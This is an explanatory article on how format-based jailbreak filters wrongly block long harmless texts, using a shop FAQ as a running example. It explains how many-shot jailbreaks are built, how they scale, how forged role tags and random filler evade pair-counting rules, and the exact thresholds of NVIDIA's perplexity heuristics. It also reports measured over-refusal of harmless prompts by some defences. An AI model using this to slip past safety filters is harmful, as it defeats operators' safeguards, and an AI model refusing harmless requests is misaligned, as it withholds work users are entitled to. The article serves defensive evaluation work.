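# False positives of format-based jailbreak filters on legitimate long texts

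## How format-based filters work and how their errors are counted

Companies that offer a chatbot or an AI agent often run a smaller program, or filter, in front of the language model to block incoming text that looks like an attack. Some filters rely partly or wholly on the text's form, such as the number of question-and-answer pairs, the speaker labels, the length, the markup, or how predictable the wording is. Attackers use such forms, but so do people who write FAQs, exam sets, interview transcripts and tutoring logs, so a filter that reacts to form will block some of their work. Nobody seems to have published block rates for those four kinds of document specifically, so the available evidence comes from texts that resemble them more or less closely.

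Suppose the support manager of an online shop pastes a 60-item customer FAQ into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version. The FAQ is formatted as a chat, so each item has a line starting "Customer:" and a line starting "Assistant:". At 80 words an item, the text runs to nearly 5,000 words. It also contains some HTML tags copied from the shop's website.

Nothing in the document is harmful, but several of its features could set off a filter. Sixty exchanges in a row look like many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes as a faux dialogue in a single prompt, in which an AI assistant readily answers harmful questions. The speaker labels look like role tags, which identify the speaker to a model and which an attacker may forge. The HTML could look like an attempt to imitate the system's own formatting. The text is also long, and attackers sometimes need length.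 Finally, it has low perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives each next word-piece a one-in-eight chance on (geometric) average, the perplexity is 8. Stock sentences about returns and delivery times score low. Filters more commonly look for high perplexity, which is typical of gibberish, but a rule can also flag long texts for low perplexity, as one of NVIDIA's does.

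### Attacks, detectors and signatures

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model do what its safety training or its operator forbids. Prompt injection is text placed in an input or document to give the model instructions that its operator or user did not intend. If someone had planted a line in the shop's FAQ telling the chatbot to reveal the shop's customer list, that line would be an injection, and the manager who pasted the FAQ would be a victim of the attack.

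Researchers don't use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" consistently. In *Detection Method for Prompt Injection*, Ji, Li and Mao (2025) classify many-shot attacks as "direct" prompt injection, though most other writers call them jailbreaks. The label makes little difference for harmless documents, since a product sold as either kind of filter can block an FAQ.

A detector is a rule or classifier that screens text before or after the main model runs and can flag or block it. A format signature, sometimes called a syntactic signature, is a feature of a text's form, not its meaning, that a detector treats as a sign of attack. Ji and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they divide attacks into semantic ones, recognizable by words such as "ignore" or "disregard", and structural ones, recognizable by their sentence patterns.

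### Three kinds of filter

The survey *SoK* (2025) classifies jailbreak guardrails as rule-based, model-based or LLM-based. False positives on long harmless texts depend more on what a filter reacts to than on which of these types it is.

Hand-written format rules are the easiest to inspect. A developer's blog post, *I Caught a Jailbreak Attack That Hides Inside Normal Conversations*, gives a simplified version of one that omits the full detector's check for a drift from harmless to harmful topics. The code looks for the label "Human:" followed later by "Assistant:" and counts the matches. It passes a text with fewer than four matches and flags any text with eight or more. It flags a text with four to seven only if one of the matched stretches contains a word from a short list that includes "bomb", "exploit" and "hack".

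The shop's FAQ passes this rule because its labels are "Customer:" and not "Human:". If every label were changed to "Human:", the rule would flag the document, with 60 matches against a limit of eight. Cutting the FAQ to five items might not help, because the code searches for "hack" as a string of letters and would count "What do I do if someone hacks my account?" as a harmful signal. These conclusions come from reading the simplified code, without any experiment.

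Ji and colleagues built a softer version, in which the question-and-answer format alone does not block a text. A regular expression (a search pattern for text) uses punctuation to count question-and-answer pairs. According to the main text, a yes/no feature switches on when the count reaches 3, but according to the appendix, the count must exceed 3. A 60-item FAQ switches the feature on under either rule, assuming the expression recognises its punctuation. A small neural network then classifies the text using this feature, nine other yes/no features and the output of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that turns text into numbers. Because a pattern does not always mean an attack, Ji and colleagues also generated paired training examples for each pattern. In principle the network can learn to discount the pair count when the content is innocent, but whether it does so for an FAQ depends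 on its training data.

Most current detectors are trained classifiers, which can come to rely on format even though nobody writes a rule about, say, question-and-answer pairs into them. Developers train the classifier on thousands of texts labelled "attack" or "harmless", and training strengthens whatever features separate the two groups. If the attacks often contain role tags or long runs of examples, while the harmless texts are short chat requests, the classifier can separate them well by format without learning anything subtler. Researchers call this a shortcut. The resulting tendency to flag harmless text because it contains cues common in attacks is called over-defence.

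Detectors can also learn shortcuts from the harmless examples in their training data. According to the model card for *ogma prompt injection*, a small open detector, its developers discarded the templated filler that their datasets supplied as harmless examples, because training on it made the detector flag ordinary instructions.

Filters sometimes react to form by design. In a forum thread titled *I trained a Prompt Injection Classifier Using a 14M Parameter Discriminator*, a contributor describes different definitions of "attack" that a developer might choose. The label could cover only text that actively tries to replace existing instructions, or it could cover any text that looks like an attack, even in documentation or test data. The broader definition makes for a sensitive first filter but produces more false positives. Under that definition, flagging the FAQ might not count as a classifier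 error, though it would still be a mistake for the shop.

Classifiers of harmful content judge a text by its subject matter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, decides whether a text is unsafe and, if so, assigns it to a category of harm. A returns policy fits none of these categories, however many pairs it contains. Content classifiers also make errors, for instance on a toxicology exam, but mostly because of the subject matter. They serve here as a comparison. If a content classifier passes a text that a form-based detector blocks, the text's form is more likely to be the reason for the block.

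### A block is not a refusal

When the manager's request fails, the screen may show the same apology whether the main model refused the request or the detector blocked it. The difference matters for measurement because the model has read a text it refuses but never sees one the detector blocks. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, point out that a user can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing, whereas a block at the gateway is final.

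Rephrasing is an especially poor remedy when a filter detects a format signature. Rewording the request at the end doesn't change the sixty exchanges above it. The manager would have to change the document, and she probably has no idea that it is the problem.

A study that counts only failed requests doesn't separate blocks by the detector from refusals by the model, so a deployer can't tell which of the two to adjust. Separating them is harder when the detector is itself a large language model, since it may decline to classify a text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, excludes refused and malformed responses from the count except where its analysis explicitly treats refusals as flags. Either choice is defensible, but the two can give different error rates for the same detector.

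### Counting the errors

Most trained detectors return a score, often an estimated probability of attack. The surrounding system uses that score to choose an action, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes as blocking the input, flagging it for review, or trusting it. The threshold is the score at which the detector flags an input. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. Many detectors ship with a threshold of 0.5, which is a convention and may not suit a particular system's traffic.

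A false positive is a harmless input that the detector flags. Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.
- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that it flags.

Neither answers the question a deployer has when an alert comes in, which is how likely the flagged text is to be an attack. That is precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, and it depends on a third quantity, the share *p* of attacks in the traffic:

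$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}$$

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the detector correctly flags as attacks. The denominator adds the share that is harmless but flagged by mistake.

If a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% screens 10,000 documents, of which 10 are attacks, it catches 9 of the attacks and also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless documents. Only 9 of its roughly 109 flags are right, so its precision is a little over 8%, even though most people would call a detector with those two rates good.

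Catching all ten attacks would raise precision to only 9%, whereas cutting the FPR to a tenth would raise it to 47%. The table keeps the TPR at 90% and varies the other two quantities.

| Share of attacks in the traffic | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

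Axelsson (1999) made the same point about software that watches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. Even with perfect detection, an FPR of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to have stopped paying attention by then.

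Nobody knows *p* with any confidence for most chatbots. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in the August 2026 risk list of OWASP, a non-profit for software security, even though recorded incidents are relatively few. Incident counts don't measure attempts, so they can't supply a value for *p*, but they hardly suggest that attacks make up half of any chatbot's traffic. Test sets often do contain that large a share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' activity records, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Precision measured on such a set is a very poor guide to precision in deployment, so the deployer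 should recompute it from the TPR and FPR with a realistic *p*.

The recomputed figure still assumes that the two rates stay the same when the traffic changes, which is doubtful for format signatures. Suppose a rule flags every long FAQ and no other harmless text. Its FPR is 1% where long FAQs make up 1% of harmless traffic, and 30% at a firm that builds help pages, where they make up 30%. For the manager with her 60 items, it is 100%. An overall FPR is an average over kinds of document, so it can be low even if the filter blocks every harmless document of one kind.

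A false positive rate (FPR) measured on a small sample is imprecise. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold on 100 harmless queries so that the FPR there is at most 1%, which allows one flagged query. Because of sampling error, the true rate on similar queries could still be around 5%. The developer who counts "Human:" labels tested that rule on 20 harmless prompts. Even if the rule flagged none of them, its true FPR could still be 14%.

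The error rate also depends on what a system treats as one input. Some systems score a whole document, some cut it into windows (fixed-length pieces) and score each, and others score every tool output, the text that a database or calendar returns to an AI agent. More pieces mean more chances of a false alarm. If an agent reads 20 harmless tool outputs during a task and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them at random, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real errors are unlikely to be random in this way because outputs from one tool tend to share a form. Some tasks would nearly always contain a false flag and others hardly ever would. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports the share of tasks with at least one flagged output alongside the FPR per output.

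### What a false positive costs

In the simplest case, a false positive blocks the request and the manager gets no summary. If an agent is doing the work, the whole task can fail, since one blocked tool output may hold up every step that depends on it. Some systems instead pass the flagged conversation to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

False positives also take up staff time. Someone has to strip the labels out of the FAQ, or split it into pieces and paste them in one by one, and the operator's staff may have to read the alerts. Splunk's *Detection*, a search rule the security company publishes for logs of Claude models on Amazon's cloud, matches strings such as "act as" and "you must". Because legitimate prompts often contain these strings, Splunk presents the rule as a starting point for an analyst's own search and tells the analyst to look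 for corroborating signs in the surrounding conversation.

The acceptable number of false positives depends on how much damage a missed attack would do. In the example of 10,000 documents, the detector stops about eleven harmless documents for every attack it catches. Blocking everything it flags is worthwhile only if letting one attack through does more damage than blocking eleven harmless documents. That is easy to believe for an agent that can move money, but much less obvious for a chatbot that shortens FAQs, particularly because an attack that gets past the detector must still get past the main model, which may refuse it.

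## Many-shot jailbreaking and the defences tested against it

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant helps with something harmful. A few hundred of these may get a safety-trained model to do the same, but five rarely will. In Anthropic's 2024 tests on its own Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 shots (example exchanges) and worked consistently with 256. On questions that probe for malign personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

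Most of the defences researchers have tried retrain the model or alter the prompt rather than block it, so strictly speaking they have no false-positive rate. Any harm to someone with a long innocent document would be a needless refusal, a worse answer or a damaged text. Rules that count question-and-answer pairs do block prompts, but the only evidence on how often a plain counting rule blocks harmless text is one developer's test on 20 prompts.

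### Why a long run of examples works

To build the attack, Anthropic's researchers had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, added the question they wanted answered, and sent it all as one message.

The attack exploits in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown a list of English words with French translations will translate the next English word. Similarly, a model shown a list of harmful questions with helpful answers tends to answer the next harmful question helpfully.

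Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured how many-shot jailbreaking changes the internal activity of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They put between 1 and 16 harmful exchanges before a fixed harmful question and recorded the activity at the last word. With one exchange, the activity resembled that for other harmful prompts, and the model refused. It shifted further each time the number of exchanges doubled, and at 16 it resembled that for harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues interpret the examples as temporary fine-tuning on harmful data, though their mathematical argument for this is only a first-order approximation.

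Anthropic found that the strength of the attack follows a power law in the number of shots *n*:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ shots})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left-hand side measures how improbable the harmful answer is under the model, so an attacker wants it low. *C* sets its starting level, α sets how fast it falls as shots are added, and *K* is the level it cannot fall below. If *K* is 0 and α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of shots halves the left-hand side.

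Anthropic also measured ordinary in-context learning on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic problems, and accuracy improved along the same kind of curve. A simplified calculation in the paper suggests why. It assumes that one component of the model averages a signal from each example, and that each signal combines the general task with noise specific to that example. The noise in an average of *n* examples shrinks as 1/√*n*, which under some further assumptions produces a power law with α = 1/2. The calculation applies equally to harmful and harmless examples. Anthropic did not test whether real models work this way, but warned that if the attack and ordinary in-context learning use the same circuits, it may be hard to stop the first without damaging the second.

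Developers put long runs of examples into prompts on purpose, so blocking such prompts would be a real loss. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* reports significant gains on a wide variety of tasks from increasing the number of examples from a few to hundreds or thousands. Google Cloud's *Long context* guide for Gemini developers recommends trying this when a model isn't yet good enough for production. A shop that wants its chatbot to sort complaints in the house style might paste in 300 old complaints, each followed by the right answer. That prompt follows the guide's advice but has the form of a many-shot jailbreak. According to the same guide, a million-token prompt can hold the transcripts of more than 200 podcast episodes, which are also full of speaker labels and questions.

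### Anthropic's own defences

The simplest complete defence would be a shorter context window, since an attacker can't use 256 shots if only 20 fit. Anthropic rejected this in its public summary of the research because it would take long inputs away from everybody else, in effect judging that a length limit has too many false positives.

Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on many-shot attacks paired with harmless replies. This raised *C* but left α nearly unchanged, so the attack still worked with more shots. With α at 0.5 and *K* at 0, for example, doubling *C* means the attacker needs four times as many shots to have the same effect. That might be enough to protect a model with a small context window, but Anthropic also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak can reduce the number of shots needed.

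The fine-tuning experiment gives one hint that this defence could make the model less useful to ordinary users. After enough training, harmless examples in the prompt no longer made the model more likely to give the harmless answers they illustrated. This may only mean that the model had already learned to give such answers without examples. Anthropic's test doesn't settle whether examples would still work for the shop with 300 sorted complaints, which depends on them.

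Changing the prompt worked much better. In the full paper, a "Cautionary Warning Defense", which adds one warning before the user's text and another after it, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Both figures are for 205-shot attacks in a single category of harm, deception. The experiment used no classifier, and every prompt got the warnings. In its summary, Anthropic attributes the drop to one of the methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt", so readers could easily mistake the 2% for a detector's performance.

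Anthropic published no false-positive rate for this defence. The experiment couldn't have produced one because all 256 test questions were harmful, and the paper leaves the effect on usefulness to future work. The warning includes a note that the question may be harmless and an instruction to consider the intent carefully. This might limit needless refusals, but it is unknown whether it does so for a 60-item FAQ. If Anthropic did put a classifier in front of the modification in its products, as the summary seems to imply, neither document gives the classifier's error rates.

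### Fine-tuning and the removal of role tags

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) examined much more closely how defences might harm ordinary use. Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic paper. They tested two defences, separately and together, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with a context window of 8,192 tokens.

Chat models mark each speaker's turn with special tokens called role tags. One defence was for the company hosting the model to strip these tags from anything a user types, so that a forged dialogue would no longer look like a real one. An attacker would naturally respond by inventing substitutes, such as "(Assistant)". Ackerman and Panickssery tested this by assuming that the host had stripped the real tags and running attacks with made-up ones.

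The other defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks of 8 to 65 shots, half with real tags and half with made-up ones. Each attack ended with the assistant breaking the pattern and replying properly. The rest were ordinary conversations about science and everyday matters, and number-sequence puzzles intended to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

Both defences worked, at least on this model. Two larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged the replies to 100 attacks from each of four datasets, most of them at 48 shots. On the dataset designed to make the model insult its user, the original model replied appropriately only 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge. After fine-tuning, the model replied appropriately at least 96% of the time on all four datasets. With tag removal alone, the original model replied appropriately 99% or 100%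 of the time on the three datasets of harmful questions, but only 27% or 46% of the time on the insult dataset.

The result for tag removal may not apply to stronger models. When Anthropic swapped the labels, translated them or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the attack on Claude 2.0 seemed to become slightly more effective. A later version of Anthropic's paper adds that unfamiliar labels come to resemble the real ones inside the model as examples accumulate. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to understand the made-up tags, in which case tag removal would protect a stronger model less. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) also suggests this, since it found that models rely on a text's style when the style and the role tags conflict.

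### What refusal counts miss

The first side effect Ackerman and Panickssery checked for was over-refusal, meaning refusal of a request that the model could safely answer. They used prompts from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and rewrite each one as five harmless requests that still sound suspicious, such as one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a "hard" subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, plus 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse. Because the hard prompts were chosen for having been refused, the refusal rate on them is much higher than a deployer would see in normal traffic.

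Ackerman and Panickssery tested their fine-tuned model on 200 hard prompts and 200 toxic ones. It refused significantly fewer of the hard prompts than the original model did, and at least as many of the toxic ones. This is better than one might expect, because models usually gain on one measure by losing on the other. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones.

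The OR-Bench prompts, however, are short single requests with alarming subject matter. A model could score very well on them and still mishandle every long document that has dull subject matter but a suspicious format, such as an FAQ about returns.

The second check comes closer to legitimate many-shot prompting. Each prompt contained between 1 and 64 examples of a string of 16 ones and zeros followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens". There were no instructions, and the model had to continue the pattern. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. This is good evidence that the training hadn't destroyed in-context learning, although the training data included number puzzles presented in much the same way. The check also used strings of digits rather than dialogues, and the fine-tuning had specifically taught the model to break the pattern in certain dialogues.

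On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with one follow-up each, a GPT-4 judge gave the original model 7.85 out of 10 and the fine-tuned model 7.73. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.33 to 0.57, so there may be no loss. However, the benchmark uses only two-turn conversations, so it doesn't measure losses in longer ones.

A drawback did appear in long conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery took real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public talks to chatbots, and built other prompts from long runs of unrelated harmless questions, each with a polite answer. Both models then produced the next reply. The judges saw the two replies side by side, in both orders, and picked the more appropriate one. In a separate test, they judged each reply on its own as appropriate or not.

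| Conversations | Judge | Prefers original | Prefers fine-tuned | Original appropriate alone | Fine-tuned appropriate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 22% | 93% | 88% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 18% | 78% | 69% |
| Unrelated harmless questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 23% | 100% | 99% |
| Unrelated harmless questions | GPT-4 Turbo | 59% | 20% | 98% | 97% |

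In every row the judge preferred the original model by more than two to one. The percentages don't add up to 100, presumably because a judge sometimes changed its choice when the order changed. The fine-tuned model hadn't started refusing, but according to Ackerman and Panickssery, its replies had fewer lists and less explanation. When asked how to reduce the risk of diabetes, the original began a numbered list with a reason for each item, while the fine-tuned model wrote a short paragraph. Some people would prefer the paragraph, and the judges were language models, which may favour the style they were trained to write in. But a deployer who counted only refusals would have recorded no change, or even an improvement, on conversations where the judges rated the replies clearly worse.

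None of the differences in the last two columns is statistically significant, but each set has only 100 conversations, which is too few to rule out a substantial drop. The confidence interval for the Chatbot Arena conversations allows a drop of 13 percentage points by one judge's ratings and 21 by the other's. The judges also make mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 22% of the original model's replies to these conversations, although Ackerman and Panickssery say that neither model ever produced a truly inappropriate reply to them.

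The unrelated harmless questions are probably the closest match in this research to the shop's FAQ, because both are a series of self-contained questions and answers. But the model had to answer one more question, whereas the support manager wants it to shorten the sixty it already has. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that adding more, and more varied, harmless conversations to the training data would remove the change in style. They didn't test this, but it seems plausible because their ordinary conversations came from only two sources.

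They also tried to steer the model's internal activity to help it distinguish the user's words from its own. Every setting either had no effect on the jailbreak or also disrupted ordinary processing of the prompt. This fits Anthropic's worry that the attack and the useful ability depend on the same mechanisms, though the failure of one method is weak evidence for it.

### What tag removal would do to a pasted transcript

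Ackerman and Panickssery did not test tag removal on harmless documents. Their experiments cover how an attacker would respond to it, so its effect on a harmless transcript has to be inferred from how the method works.

If the host strips only the model's special tokens, few users will notice. The shop's FAQ labels its speakers with the ordinary words "Customer:" and "Assistant:", which are not special tokens, and nearly all interviews and tutoring logs also use ordinary words. The exceptions are technical texts, such as a programmer's notes on chat formats or an export of training data, where the tokens are part of what the user wants to discuss.

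A host might go further and delete ordinary labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", because attackers can use those too. The FAQ would remain fairly clear, since a question followed by an answer is easy to recognise without labels, but a tutoring log would be harder to follow. If a student proposes a wrong method, the tutor asks about it, and the student then corrects herself, a model asked to assess the tutor from the unlabelled log could attribute the wrong method to him. A similar error in an interview summary could do more harm, because a journalist may quote the summary.

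In all of these cases, the user gets a fluent answer based on a damaged text, with no refusal or block, and may never learn that the text was changed. Counting only refusals or flagged inputs would give this defence an error rate of zero. A fairer test would compare answers about the same transcripts with and without their labels, including answers to questions about who said what, and would take few resources to run.

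The broader deletion also seems to add little security. An attacker can invent new labels faster than a host can list them, and a host that instead deleted anything resembling a speaker's name would ruin interviews and play scripts too.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues propose SafeEnd, a defence that leaves the user's text unchanged and adds the same exchange after every request. In that exchange, someone asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. SafeEnd needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

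On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on one benchmark from 63.5% to 4.2% (the paper gives the number of shots as both 32 and 64). The same exchange reduced the rate only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, and to 42.5% when placed in the middle. Anthropic had earlier put 20 refusals at the start of the prompt, which lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Their position may explain the small effect, since the warning that worked had a part at the end.

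Chen and colleagues measured the effect on harmless prompts with XSTest and OKTest, two sets of safe requests that a cautious model might refuse. For comparison, they included MUSE, a defence that fine-tunes the model. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each version refused.

| Defence | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OKTest | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
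| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

SafeEnd barely changed refusals in three of the four columns. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so a rise of 0.2 percentage points is less than one prompt. Qwen's refusals on OKTest did double, though from a very low level. MUSE, however, tripled Llama's refusals on XSTest. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning reduced refusals on a different benchmark, so retraining a model against these attacks can evidently raise or lower over-refusal.

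Chen and colleagues also ran two tests with long harmless inputs, which is rarer and more useful here. One of them, Loong, asks questions about several documents at once. Across four models and both tests, all eight scores fell by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, which a deployer would probably accept. The largest fall was on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 63.3 to 62.6.

These tests measure whether the model finds the right answer in long documents, and nothing suggests that the documents consisted of questions and answers. The shop's FAQ faces a more specific risk because SafeEnd's addition is also a question with an answer. After 60 such pairs and a request to shorten them, the model would receive one more pair, which ends in a refusal. It might include that pair in the summary or treat the refusal as the reply to the manager. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the addition may interact with an application's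 own formatting, but they report no test on documents of this kind.

### Counting question-and-answer pairs

A filter that counts pairs looks like the obvious way to catch many-shot attacks, since the attack can't do without a long run of examples. Anthropic considered the possibility that a monitor could look for repeated turns between a user and an assistant, and this was the reason it tested other labels. As the labels made little difference to the attack, a rule that looks for "Human:" and "Assistant:" is easy to evade. The rule's author can widen it to cover any alternation of questions and answers, but then it also covers exam sets and interviews. (Microsoft's Prompt Shields goes some way in this direction by treating embedded conversations as a type of attack.)

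Choosing the limit is no easier, because the number of shots an attack needs varies by model. Attacks with 5 shots failed on Claude 2.0, but in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, 4 shots were enough to make Llama-3.1-8B reply inappropriately to at least 40% of the prompts designed to elicit insults. A limit that protects the weaker model would have to be about four pairs, and almost all FAQs are longer than that. A limit of 100 would spare most FAQs but let through attacks that work on many models, particularly if the attacker combines them with another jailbreak.

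Counting question-and-answer pairs may not measure what makes these attacks work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length matters more than carefully crafted harmful examples, and that even random filler text can get past a model's safety training. An attacker can therefore fill the context without using any pairs, and a filter that counts pairs will miss that attack while blocking a legitimate FAQ.

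In the developer's post *I Caught a Jailbreak Attack That Hides Inside Normal Conversations*, the first version of the rule flagged any prompt with four or more pairs labelled "Human:" and "Assistant:". It flagged six of 20 harmless educational prompts, a false positive rate of 30%. The developer gives the example of a chemistry teacher who asks four questions in a row, which triggered the rule because of the number of exchanges, not the subject. With so few prompts, the true rate for similar texts could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

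The developer then added the suspicious-word condition for texts with four to seven pairs. The FPR on the 20 prompts fell to 0%, and the full system, which includes other detectors, caught all 30 attacks in the test. But the filter still flags any text with eight or more pairs under those labels, whatever its topic, so none of the 20 prompts can have had that many. The 0% therefore applies only to shorter exchanges, and the FPR for longer ones with those labels is 100%.

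The developer justifies the limit of eight by saying that at this scale the examples influence the model whatever their topic. If that is right, the chemistry teacher's ninth question also influences the model, but she wants that influence.

A better rule would probably require some sign of harm at every length. Anthropic's attacks consist of harmful questions with compliant answers, so a filter that checked the content of the pairs could catch them and let the returns policy through. It would miss attacks that use harmless padding, where only the last line is harmful, and a classifier that scores the whole text may miss a single line in a very long input. The deployer could catch some of these attacks by screening the final request separately. There is little reason for a content filter to block the shop's final request, which is to shorten an FAQ.

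## NVIDIA's length and perplexity rules

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library for adding filters to chatbots, includes two jailbreak rules based only on a text's length and perplexity. One would almost certainly block the shop's FAQ, along with most other fluent English documents longer than a few hundred words. The other would probably let the FAQ through, but it is good at catching only one kind of attack.

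Switching on the library's "jailbreak detection heuristics" enables both rules. NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents them as a fast, cheap alternative to having a large language model check every input. When the tutorial's example attack triggers the filter, the user sees "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", which reads like a refusal by the chatbot's model.

### How the rules work

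The length rule divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags the input if the result exceeds 89.79. A text therefore scores high if it is long, predictable or both. GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, computes the perplexity.

According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the threshold of 89.79 is the mean score of a collection of jailbreaks from three public datasets. NVIDIA took harmless texts from the same datasets and added 1,000 examples from Dolly-15k, a set of ordinary instructions. At this threshold, the rule catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 7.44%.

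The prefix/suffix rule applies only to texts of more than 20 words. It computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of the input, and flags the input if either exceeds 1,845.65. It is designed to catch GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that attaches a string to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until a model is likely to comply. The string usually looks like gibberish, so its perplexity is very high.

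NVIDIA generated 50 GCG attacks and set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among them. The rule catches 49 of the 50, with an FPR of 0.04% on the same harmless texts. That detection rate is weak evidence, because a threshold chosen this way will always catch about 49 of the 50 attacks used to choose it. The FPR is more informative, because the harmless texts were not used to set the threshold.

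The two rules treat perplexity in opposite ways. A GCG attack of 300 characters with a perplexity of 1,000 scores only 0.3 on the length rule, so that rule will never catch it. The length rule is presumably meant for jailbreaks that people write by hand, which can be long and fluent. It would also flag a many-shot attack with 256 exchanges, but it would flag an FAQ for the same reason.

### Why long harmless texts score so high

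NVIDIA publishes the spread of the length rule's scores:

| Length divided by perplexity | Jailbreaks | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |

The median harmless text scores far from the threshold. But the mean for harmless texts is 11 times the median and above the 75th percentile, so a minority of them must have extremely high scores. The highest harmless score is about two and a half times the highest jailbreak score.

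This long tail follows from the formula. Perplexity can't fall below 1, and for fluent English it usually stays well above that, whereas length has no upper limit. At the same perplexity, a text that is twice as long scores twice as high.

The same formula gives a rough length limit for harmless documents, assuming they have a typical perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 Large has a perplexity between 16.44 and 19.44 on Wikipedia text, depending on how much context the model gets for each prediction. At a perplexity of 20, the length rule flags anything longer than 89.79 × 20, or about 1,796 units.

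The length is probably measured in characters. NVIDIA's documentation for the code, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, doesn't specify the unit, but the function takes a Python string, and Python's standard length function counts characters. At six characters per word, including the space, 1,796 characters is about 300 words. The table repeats the calculation for other perplexities.

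| Perplexity | Longest text that passes, in characters | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 898 | 150 |
| 20 | 1,796 | 300 |
| 50 | 4,490 | 750 |
| 100 | 8,979 | 1,500 |

These limits follow from the formula, and NVIDIA has not published block rates by length to check them against. The real limit for many texts may be somewhat above 300 words, because GPT-2 has less context in a short text and so predicts it less accurately. Typing errors and odd formatting also raise perplexity, so a 500-word interview transcript full of half-finished sentences might pass when a polished article of the same length would be blocked.

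The shop's FAQ has about 4,800 words, or 28,800 characters. At a perplexity of 20, it scores 1,440, which is 16 times the threshold. It would need a perplexity above 320 to pass, and text that unpredictable would hardly be usable as an FAQ. If the rule counted words instead of characters, the FAQ would score 240, and the rule would still block it.

To let this FAQ pass, a deployer would have to raise the threshold to at least 1,440. Every jailbreak in NVIDIA's data scores lower than that, so the rule would no longer catch any of them. The manager could get around the rule by pasting three items at a time, but that would take 20 messages.

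For fluent English, the rule is effectively a length limit of the kind Anthropic rejected as a defence against many-shot jailbreaking. The limit is a few hundred words, far shorter than any context window on the market.

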